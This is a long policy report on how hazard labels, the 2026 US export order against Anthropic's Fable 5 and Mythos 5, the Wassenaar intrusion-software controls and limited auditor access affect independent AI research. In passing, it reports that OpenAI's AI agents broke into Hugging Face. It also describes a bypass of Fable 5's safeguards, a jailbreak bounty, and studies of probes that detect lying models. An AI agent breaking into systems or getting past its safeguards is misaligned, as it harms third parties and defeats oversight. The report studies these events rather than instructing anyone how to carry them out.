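These figures partly answer the question about false alarms. Six outside firms did most of the checking, and 9.4% of the flaws they and Anthropic examined weren't real. But the model had filtered its own findings before anyone checked them, so the rate in its raw output is unknown. The severity ratings also look less reliable than they did in April. Contractors had agreed exactly with 89% of the first 198 ratings, but only 62% of the flaws in the larger check deserved a high or critical rating.

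Only 14% of the reported flaws had patches. Anthropic expected many more patches because most reports were recent, but it acknowledged that maintainers were overloaded and that some had asked it to slow down. A longer head start may not help defenders much if they have too few people to repair the flaws.

### Who had to wait

Even an invitation didn't guarantee access. Daniel Stenberg is the lead developer of curl, an open-source data transfer program that runs in phones, cars and servers. He accepted an offer of access through the Linux Foundation and signed the contract, but never received access. Someone else eventually scanned the code for him, he writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026).

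The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg's team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability, dismissed three as false alarms, and classed the other as an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing. But curl is one of the most thoroughly checked programs, and other AI tools had already led to two or three hundred fixes in the previous 8–10 months, so there was less left to find. Stenberg cautioned that Mythos might do better on other software.

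Stenberg got a larger sample in November from OSS-Scanner, Anthropic's service for scanning open-source projects. *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that the service sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities. His team accepted five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. So 91% of the reports described a real problem, but only 11% described a vulnerability by curl's standards, which the project had recently tightened. Anthropic doesn't appear to say which model the service uses, so this isn't a test of Mythos. But it shows how much a scanner's success rate can depend on who decides what counts as a vulnerability.

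Academics and specialists in less common software were also mostly outside the first group. Schneier and Lie argue that this left a gap, because models do best on software that resembles their training data, and the first partners mostly make or use that kind. The software in medical devices, industrial controls and regional banking systems resembles it less. An expert in one of these fields might get much more out of Mythos than Anthropic's staff could, and so might an attacker with the same expertise. Each new user also adds some risk of theft or misuse, which is a fair argument for admitting specialists gradually.

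On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) lists power, water, healthcare and communications among the industries that the first group covered poorly. It includes safety testers and maintainers of critical open-source software among its priorities for later expansions. Anthropic chose members mainly by how much damage an attack on their software could do, which is sensible for defence but doesn't favour people who want to study the model.

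European authorities waited longer than many American companies. Schaefer (2026), in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, reported on 12 May that the European Union had no access. By 1 June, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026), Anthropic had agreed to give ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access. ENISA did not begin testing until about three months later. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* attributes the wait to long negotiations over the scope of access and to a US export order, so Anthropic's own caution explains only part of the delay.

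ENISA eventually got access to Mythos 5, but not to the newer Mythos 5.1. AISI didn't receive 5.1 either, according to an insider cited by Techzine. If so, even AISI, which had done the most to verify Anthropic's claims, could not count on testing the next version.

### One model in two versions

The public got access to a model of this class on 9 June, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The two share the same underlying model, but Mythos lacks some of Fable's classifiers, and Anthropic offered it only to vetted users. By November both had reached version 5.2, and security professionals and life scientists could apply for the less restricted model through verification programmes.

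The split suggests that the danger label was a real reason for holding Mythos Preview back, since Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public once it had filters for it. Cost may also have contributed, because even with Fable 5, which was less than half the price of Mythos Preview, Anthropic planned to limit subscribers' use until it had enough computing capacity.

The timing is harder to assess from outside. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later it judged its own to be strong enough. The company may have been finishing its tests, and it did let outsiders look for weaknesses. Participants in a public bounty programme spent more than 1,000 hours trying to find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats the safeguards across many requests. None succeeded,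 but AISI made progress towards one in a brief test.

Anyone can now use Fable to study how the model writes code, reasons or makes mistakes, since more than 95% of sessions involved no handover, according to Anthropic's early figures. But an outsider who tries to measure its hacking ability ends up measuring the filter or the weaker model behind it. In Anthropic's tests with the handover turned off, the classifiers stopped Fable from making any progress on offensive tasks. In the results published with Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the model scores 76.3% on a test of simulated cyberattacks, but that is the restricted version's score, and a researcher who wants to check it has to apply to Anthropic first.

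## What happens to research when governments put software under export control?

A government can cut off users whom a developer has already approved. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic switched both off for everyone, and the public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July. There is little evidence yet of how this affected research, but an international control on hacking tools, adopted in 2013 and corrected in 2017, has a longer record.

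### Exporting without sending anything abroad

An export control allows export only with a licence, which the government can refuse. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system for most dual-use items. Its rules cover physical goods and "technology", which includes information needed to develop or use a controlled item.

Export rules also apply inside the country, because people can carry information abroad in their heads. If a company releases controlled technology or source code (the human-readable form of a program) to a foreign person on American soil, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country, called a deemed export. For example, a laboratory in Boston may need a licence to show controlled source code to a Brazilian doctoral student on a student visa, because doing so counts as exporting the code to Brazil.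 The laboratory does not need a licence to show the same code to a Brazilian colleague with permanent residence in the United States.

BIS normally publishes its rules, but it can also notify a single company by letter that a particular transaction now needs a licence. These "is informed" letters take effect at once, without public consultation. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), BIS had used them to block sales of advanced chips to China but had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

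### The order of 12 June

The US government's letter directing Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on a Friday. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including those employed by Anthropic. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* says the company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply.

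Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Many people also reach a model through another company's software, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig warns in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that such indirect use by a foreign employee could count as a deemed export. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for all customers and left its other models online, including Claude Opus 4.8.

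The letter was secret until Bloomberg published it four days later. It cited a regulation about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter nevertheless applied to foreigners of every nationality and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, publicly gave the government's side. Rozenshtein summarises Sacks as saying that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and the company refused. An unnamed White House official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of begging Anthropic to cooperate.

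Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic considered the finding minor. When it tried the same tasks on other models, many weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration.

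If those tests are right, the bypass added almost no risk. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, told the Wall Street Journal that such information is far more valuable to defenders than to attackers, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*.

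Officials could still reasonably have feared that a trick that exposed minor flaws would later expose serious ones, but a rule about nationality doesn't address that fear well. The order didn't stop American criminals from using the bypass, yet it barred a British hospital's security team from using the model at all. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the government's lack of proportionate remedies for such cases.

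### Was the danger the real reason?

The government was already fighting Anthropic over other matters. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using its models, after the company refused contract terms that would have allowed any lawful use, including autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and in March the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk". Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber abilities, as one would expect if the target was the company.

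Other critics blamed Anthropic for the order. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who argued that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, a government will eventually believe it. On this view, Anthropic's own hazard label for Mythos made the order easier to justify.

These explanations can all be partly true. Two weeks later the government also asked OpenAI to limit a release, so its worries about cyber abilities extended beyond Anthropic. Danger alone is a weaker explanation for why Anthropic received an order and OpenAI only a request.

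### What changed before the order ended

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the technique in Amazon's report, and says it blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic doesn't say how much more often. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

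On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. In the letter lifting them, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Access to Mythos 5 would stay limited to approved US organisations. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to some future models and their safeguards, and significant computing power for testing and research.

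The Commerce Department didn't publish its reasoning or any criteria for acting again, so a developer or a foreign laboratory can't tell from this episode how serious a weakness has to be before a model becomes unavailable.

### Which work stopped?

Approved American organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work, lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, and other members lost it for longer. Techzine partly blames the order for the EU cybersecurity agency's three-month wait. Nobody seems to have published a count of the research projects or security repairs that the shutdown delayed.

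Most people probably lost little when Fable 5 became unavailable. The public had used it for only three days, so few long studies could have depended on it, and programmers could go back to Opus 4.8. But anyone auditing Fable 5 itself had to stop, whatever their nationality.

Several larger harms are still only predictions. Rozenshtein expects that a lasting control on a model's parameters would keep foreign researchers at American AI companies, including some needed to fix the weaknesses that worry the government, from accessing their own employers' models. The AI critic Gary Marcus predicted that Chinese-born researchers would go home. Neither prediction had much time to come true in under three weeks.

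The order may also make outsiders more reluctant to report what they find. Amazon's researchers in effect audited Fable 5's safeguards, and their report led to its withdrawal. The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing information with government testers if disclosures can trigger enforcement. A tester with a minor finding might also keep quiet to avoid causing another shutdown.

Anthropic has tried to reduce that problem by inviting researchers to submit bypasses through a reporting programme, and by drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a bypass on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily someone could discover it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first of these if, as Anthropic found, weaker models could do the same work,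 but the government wouldn't be bound by a shared scale.

### Is using a model an export?

Lawyers disagree about whether Commerce had the power to issue the order. Fable 5 users send requests and receive answers but never see the model's parameters or source code. Harvard Law Review argues that it is hard to call this a "release" of technology. BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and has written that potential access to technology is not in itself a release.

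The government could reply that users can extract a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. An expert can, with much effort, reconstruct source code from object code, yet the rules exclude object code from deemed exports.

Rozenshtein finds the government's case more plausible. Some answers, such as instructions that help build a cyber weapon, might count as controlled technology. But this justifies a ban on the whole model only if its filters fail to stop those answers, which was the point in dispute. He also notes that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, because the existing rules had not traditionally covered it. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export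 lawyer Loveless sets out the broader argument for the government, that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability these controls exist to govern.

A company challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the government lifted it. Whether using a controlled model counts as an export still matters to universities, because if it does, a department that gives its foreign students access to one may need a licence for them.

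### A voluntary review before release

Ten days before the Fable order, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which set up a less restrictive system. The government runs classified tests of models' cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which ones are "covered frontier models". That designation is an official hazard label, though outsiders can't see the tests behind it. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners.

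An earlier draft allowed 90 days. According to Lawfare, a site on law and national security, one objection to the draft was that a voluntary review could become licensing. The signed order states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also describes the system as voluntary, and raises concerns about gaps if developers decline to take part.

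OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, but at the government's request it began with around 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved each one, whereas OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government which companies were taking part. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview pending US goverment sign off*, OpenAI objected to making such a process the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from developers, cyber defenders and others. By 8 July the administration had cleared a broad launch.

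The delay is a documented change to a release, and it affected American researchers as well as foreign ones. But it was short, and there are no figures on the work it held up.

In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. He had argued in August, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, that the government now influences the standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them. OpenAI agreed to the government's request two weeks after Anthropic lost two models, so Conner considers the system voluntary in name only. His think tank often criticizes the administration, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) makes much the same argument.

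The government is right about the law, since the executive order requires no licence and OpenAI could have refused. Conner is more convincing about the incentives, because the government itself says it turned to export controls after Anthropic refused a request, and any developer would take that into account.

A formal licensing law might even suit researchers better, because it could give them published criteria, deadlines and a way to appeal. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. In October Conner was still asking which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments. If it does stop them, Britain's AI Security Institute, which tested Mythos Preview, could lose early access to American models.

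### "Intrusion software"

Governments had already tried to control software that both attackers and defenders use. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among some 40 countries to coordinate their export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. It can't enforce its control lists, so each member applies them through its own law. In 2013 Britain and France persuaded the others to add "intrusion software", after human rights groups had shown that repressive governments were using Western products to spy on dissidents. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) describes this history.

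The definition began with software "specially designed or modified" to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. The software also had to do at least one of two things:

- extract data from a device, or change the data on it
- change the normal path of a program so that it carries out instructions from outside

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement controlled products for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself. According to Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement’s Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items*, the apparent aim was to let researchers exchange samples of malicious code while restricting the companies that sell complete spying kits.

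This didn't work well because researchers exchange methods as well as samples. They usually prove that a flaw is serious by writing an exploit for it, and an exploit that gets past a computer's protections to run outside instructions fits the definition. An explanation of how to write one could then be controlled technology, and so could the programs that generate exploits automatically, which defenders use to decide which flaws to repair first.

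Bratus and colleagues also give the example of Detours, a Microsoft library that intercepts running programs and changes what they do. Companies use it to monitor software and apply security patches. The definition covered only software specially designed to defeat protections, so a lawyer might have argued that Detours fell outside it. But many security products change how other programs run, and their makers would have had to pay for that legal advice. The exemptions covered debuggers and a few other kinds of tool, but left out much of what researchers use.

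*Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) explains that software in the public domain was also exempt. This created a perverse incentive, because a researcher could publish an exploit without a licence but might need one to send it privately to a foreign software maker, which is usually the safer way to get a flaw fixed.

### The American draft of 2015

BIS proposed its version of the rule in May 2015. The draft explicitly covered products for penetration testing, in which experts break into a network with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. It also covered "proprietary research" on vulnerabilities. Hinck reports that anyone who sent an exploit abroad, or gave it to a foreign national, might have needed a licence. BIS offered no exception for security research and removed existing exemptions that would have helped many commercial products.

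The proposal drew 264 public comments, according to Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). Google called the rules dangerously broad, and the security firms Symantec and FireEye also objected. These companies had money at stake, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed the draft too. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Pardon the Intrusion* (2015) reports that Commerce dropped the proposal within months.

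Critics of the American draft rule were therefore predicting harms, and their predictions were never tested because the draft never took effect. Other countries did apply the 2013 text, and it had at least one documented effect there.

### A hacking contest loses its sponsor

Pwn2Own is a contest in which researchers win prizes for breaking into phones, browsers and other products. During the contest, Hewlett-Packard (HP), the longtime sponsor, passed their findings straight to the manufacturers for repair, often across borders. In 2015 HP withdrew from the mobile contest planned for Tokyo that November. It said import and export licences were difficult to get in real time in Wassenaar countries, according to SC Media's *HP pulls sponsorship of hacking contest over Wassenaar Arrangement*.

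Dragos Ruiu, who organised the conference, said HP's lawyers had spent more than $1 million studying the rules (Goodin, 2015, *Pwn2Own loses HP as its sponsor amid new cyberweapon restrictions*). In his announcement, Ruiu called it the "first bona fide research casualty" of the new wording (Ruiu, 2015, *PacSec (Tokyo Nov 11-12)*). He intended to hold the contest anyway and was looking for other sponsors.

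This is good evidence that the control changed HP's behaviour, because HP gave it as the reason and the timing fits. It doesn't show that any flaw went unfixed. A small research group would probably have had more trouble than HP, since it could hardly afford $1 million to find out whether it was allowed to enter.

The mobile contest was scheduled to return to Tokyo in November 2017, with more than $500,000 in prizes (Gorenc, 2017, *Mobile Pwn2Own 2017 Returns to Tokyo*). Wassenaar members didn't agree to exempt such work until a month later, so the exemptions can't explain the contest's return. The organisers may have found a way to comply with the existing rule.

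### The exemptions of 2017

The United States tried to persuade the other members to narrow the control in 2016 and failed. It succeeded in December 2017, with Moussouris among its technical advisers. The control had covered software designed to operate or communicate with intrusion software. Members narrowed it to software for the "command and control" of intrusion software, which describes a spying kit better than a testing tool. They also exempted updates that a system's owner had authorised.

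The most important change for researchers was that the control on technology no longer applied to vulnerability disclosure (reporting a flaw to those who can fix it) or cyber incident response (sharing the information needed to deal with an attack). A researcher in Tokyo could now explain an exploit to an American manufacturer under an exemption written for that purpose.

Some uncertainty remained because the broad definition of intrusion software stayed in place and, as Hinck notes, the text didn't explain how the exemptions apply to particular kinds of item. A researcher who develops an exploit technique to teach students, without reporting a particular flaw, might still need legal advice. National authorities also kept the right to check whether people who relied on an exemption had complied.

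### How the two controls compare

Both controls were so broad that they covered defenders. The 2013 text described techniques that attackers and defenders share, and the 2026 Fable order covered every use of two models, including correcting a spreadsheet. The Fable order and the 2015 draft also depended on nationality. If two engineers at the same American company did the same defensive work, only the foreign one would need a licence.

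Researchers had much more opportunity to influence the earlier control, because they could read the American draft and object before it took effect. The Fable order took effect the evening it arrived. But the United States could lift its own order in 18 days, while correcting the Wassenaar text required dozens of countries to agree.

The corrections also differed in how well they protected researchers. Wassenaar's members changed the rule, which gave people who report flaws a lasting exemption. In 2026, Anthropic instead changed its product, Fable 5. Defenders regained access, but with a filter that blocks more of their routine work, and they have no exemption if the government issues another such letter.

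The Fable order was easy to enforce because both models ran on servers Anthropic controlled. Governments can't recall hacking tools or open-weight models this way. In mid-June, while Fable 5 was offline, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download. American government evaluators judged it about six months behind leading US models, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. A foreign laboratory planning a two-year project may be safer choosing a somewhat weaker model that nobody can switch off.

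## Are hazard labels the reason independent auditors lack access?

Hazard labels are part of the reason, but trade secrets, cost and the companies' freedom to choose their own examiners probably explain more. A restricted release or an export order can suddenly cut off auditors' access to a model, but most auditors never had much access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed how outsiders were examining the leading companies' models at the end of 2025. Most had the same access as ordinary customers, and only a select few had earlier or deeper access.

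### What auditors need

An auditor with an ordinary account can find out whether a chatbot gives harmful answers. If the chatbot refuses, the auditor can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or a safeguard is hiding it. To find out, the auditor needs a version without the safeguards, which developers call a "helpful-only" model.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three depths of access. With black-box access, an auditor sends requests and reads the answers, sometimes from a helpful-only model. Grey-box access also lets the auditor see some of the model's internal numbers, such as the probability it gives each possible next word, and train the model further on new data. With white-box access, the auditor can see and change everything inside the model. Auditors also need information about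 how the company built the model, and enough time and computing power to use their access.

| What the auditor gets | A question it helps answer | Why a company might refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | Does the product give harmful answers with its safeguards on? | Some probing looks like misuse |
| A version without safeguards | Can the model do the dangerous task at all? | The auditor could misuse it |
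| Word probabilities | How likely is a rare but dangerous answer? | Rivals could work out the model's size and design |
| Further training | Could a user bring out a hidden harmful ability? | The training data and tricks could leak to attackers |
| Internal activity | Does the model have abilities or deceptions that its answers don't reveal? | Someone might reconstruct parts of the model |
| Training records | What dangerous material could the model have learned from? | Rivals could copy the company's methods |
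| Time and computing power | Does the result hold up when the auditor repeats the test? | It costs money and staff time, and may delay a release |

Hazard is the best reason to withhold a version of a model without safeguards from auditors. Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could use one to help with a cyberattack. Hazard is a much weaker reason to withhold word probabilities, because the main worry there is that outsiders will work out the model's design. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage both risks by keeping the model on their own servers, issuing temporary accounts and logging auditors' activity, as other industries already do with sensitive material.

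Release schedules probably explain short tests better than hazard does, since a more dangerous model would justify a longer test. In 2025, Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones.

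Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies as well as models, including their security and how they make safety decisions. They propose four levels of assurance. At the first, the best that current practice achieves, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this. Companies usually set the terms of deeper access in confidential contracts, so outsiders often can't tell whether a company denied an auditor access to something because it was dangerous, secret or inconvenient to provide.

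### How much access is enough?

More access doesn't always make for a better audit. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested this in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* by training small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. They varied the probe's depth of access to a model, the number of model responses it received, and its size, which was their measure of computing power.

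The simplest audit was for fairness. The probe had to estimate the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people:

Fairness gap = |average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B|

A hypothetical lending model that gives one group an average score of 0.70 and another 0.55 has a gap of 0.15. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small models with known gaps and checked how far off the probe's estimates were. Raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller probes. Using a larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, while a deeper view into the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The small gain from a deeper view makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's outputs, which an auditor can see from outside.

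The second audit tested whether a probe could catch a dishonest developer, who sometimes passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. A probe given only the final yes-or-no prediction did no better than guessing, however many queries it had. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, access to the model's raw score added 0.08 on average. The internal layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input 0.05.

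The third audit used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, and the probe had to tell lies from honest replies. These are the average results on the same scale:

| What the probe could see | With 100 transcripts | With 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| The reply and its word probabilities | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Those and one internal layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Each further layer added 0.01 or less to the score. A company could therefore give auditors who test for lying most of what they need by giving them access to one layer. But the probes were trained on models that had been told to lie. When Goyal and colleagues tried them on other kinds of lie, such as a model falsely claiming not to know something, the average score with full access fell from 0.99 to 0.67. Deeper access made the results worse for one kind of lie.

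The first two audits used tiny models with five inputs, and none of the three tested dangerous knowledge of biology or hacking. The figures also don't include the cost of running a long simulated cyberattack. They do show that the most harmful restriction depends on the audit. A limit on the number of queries, which a company may impose on every customer to save computing power, can damage a fairness audit more than withholding the model's parameters.

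### Terms of service and account bans

Even an auditor who needs only ordinary queries may break a developer's terms of service by sending them. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues surveyed OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (March 2024). The terms for popular systems banned much of what red teamers do, such as getting around safeguards or prompting a model to produce hate speech. A company could close the account of a researcher who broke these terms, or sue.

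Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts suspended during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. They found evidence of an appeals process at only three of seven companies. Many researchers preferred to test Meta's Llama 2, which they could download and run without an account that Meta could close. Some also chose less sensitive topics to avoid trouble. These observations came from informal conversations with people who had done such research, so they can't show how many others gave up.

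A company bans probing for dangerous output because it considers certain outputs harmful, and an auditor looking for them sends the same requests as someone who wants to use them. But the ban typically comes from a general usage policy that applies regardless of the model's danger grade. A researcher who switched to the company's weakest model would usually have faced the same rules, so removing a "High" label from the strongest one would not have helped.

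Other terms had nothing to do with danger. In the survey's clearest example of a suspension, Midjourney repeatedly suspended the account of an artist who showed that its image generator reproduced other people's work. The company gave no warning or explanation, and it changed its terms to threaten penalties for this kind of research. Meta's licence for Llama 2 ended a user's access if they used the model's outputs in an intellectual property lawsuit. Both companies had an interest in avoiding copyright claims.

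The seven companies have since released new models and revised many of their policies, so the survey is best read as a historical record. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* restated the survey's main finding that none of the seven offered comprehensive protection for outside research.

### The same obstacles without a danger label

*Testing the Black Box* (Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues, June 2026) describes an attempt to find out whether consumer chatbots give different people different health advice. It is a useful comparison because it concerned everyday medical questions and involved no hazard label. The researchers also wanted to measure sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users when it should correct them. For example, a sycophantic chatbot might reassure someone who keeps playing down their chest pain.

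The team invented users who differed in location, beliefs, browsing history and social circumstances, and adapted standard questionnaires on subjects such as vaccination into conversations. They ran into several obstacles that the companies had created:

- The companies didn't reveal whether a user's location, cookies or earlier conversations affected the answers, and the team couldn't always reset a session to a clean start.
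- Terms of service, rate limits and software that detects bots restricted large-scale testing.
- The models changed without traceable version numbers, so nobody could reliably repeat a test.

Researchers can get around some of these limits by connecting to a model through its API, the interface that companies provide for software developers. But the API may lack the memory and personalisation that patients get in the consumer product, and the team wanted to study those features.

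The auditors also had problems that more access from companies could not solve. Single factual questions got consistent answers, so they did not reveal the sycophancy that emerged over longer conversations. Even when answers differed, the auditors struggled to judge whether a change in tone or an omission mattered medically.

The comparison is imperfect because a company may run its health chatbot on a model that it has labelled dangerous in biology, and because bot detection helps keep out attackers as well as researchers. Gorijavolu and colleagues also don't say how many tests each obstacle stopped. Still, an auditor of vaccine advice and an auditor of bioweapons advice would both face rate limits and unannounced updates, but only the bioweapons auditor would also need an exemption from biology filters.

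### When danger lets auditors in

Labeling a model dangerous can also get an auditor access that the public doesn't have, as when Britain's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview. Forlini (2026) reports that the American government also got early access to Google's cybersecurity model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, after asking OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6.

The public may not learn much from official testing. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies can see the American government's unpublished testing framework. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that officials had told the Commerce Department's testing centre to pause public reports on its model reviews. Academics who can't test a model themselves may therefore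 also be unable to read the official results.

Europe's "systemic risk" label gives private evaluators a role. Developers of models with that label can sign the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, which commits them to giving qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. The meaning of "adequate" is still vague. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for a minor update and white-box access for a model with a large jump in abilities, so access would deepen as the danger grew.

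Illinois has gone further by making independent audits compulsory. SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, applies to developers that build the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. From 1 January 2028, they must commission audits of their compliance and publish summaries, according to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

Worry about dangerous AI motivated the Illinois law, but the law covers companies based on their revenue and the type of model, so a company can't escape an audit by rating its own model as less dangerous. This avoids the perverse incentive Anthropic described, where a company takes on costly duties by declaring its model dangerous. However, the company still hires its own auditor, and Brundage and colleagues warn that financial auditors have failed badly when they earned most of their income from a few large clients,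 as in the Enron scandal. An audit by one firm also doesn't give access to a university group that wants to check the same model.

### The fight over publishing results

In 2026 several companies agreed to let "embedded" evaluators work inside their offices. This followed the example of an investigation at OpenAI after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Goyal and colleagues report that three outside researchers had six days to answer seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

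In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that embedded evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators the same access as employees. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the negotiations who said that, as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators published. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to a rival.

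Anthropic told Reuters that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was asking only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations had already set out their own terms in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The nonprofit evaluator Transluce later published the terms of its six-week pilot at OpenAI in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. They meet some of the conditions and fall short of others:

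| What the open letter asks for | What Transluce's pilot provides |
|---|---|
| The access of a highly privileged employee | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts, which Transluce calls "not comparable" to employee-level access |
| Full editorial control | Control of the report, except for redactions and a ban on publishing results about internal-only models |
| Time-limited redactions to protect specific interests, such as privacy and security | Redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information |
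| No payment that depends on the findings | No payment at all, though OpenAI covers computing and office costs |
| Unfiltered communication with the company's board | An unredacted report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

Transluce can tell the public which requests for access OpenAI refused and whether redactions affected its conclusions. The ban on disclosing results about internal-only models is harder to work around, because the public has no other way to learn about those models. Transluce doesn't give OpenAI's reason for the ban. It could be fear of misuse, but a company also has commercial reasons to keep quiet about an unreleased product, even a harmless one.

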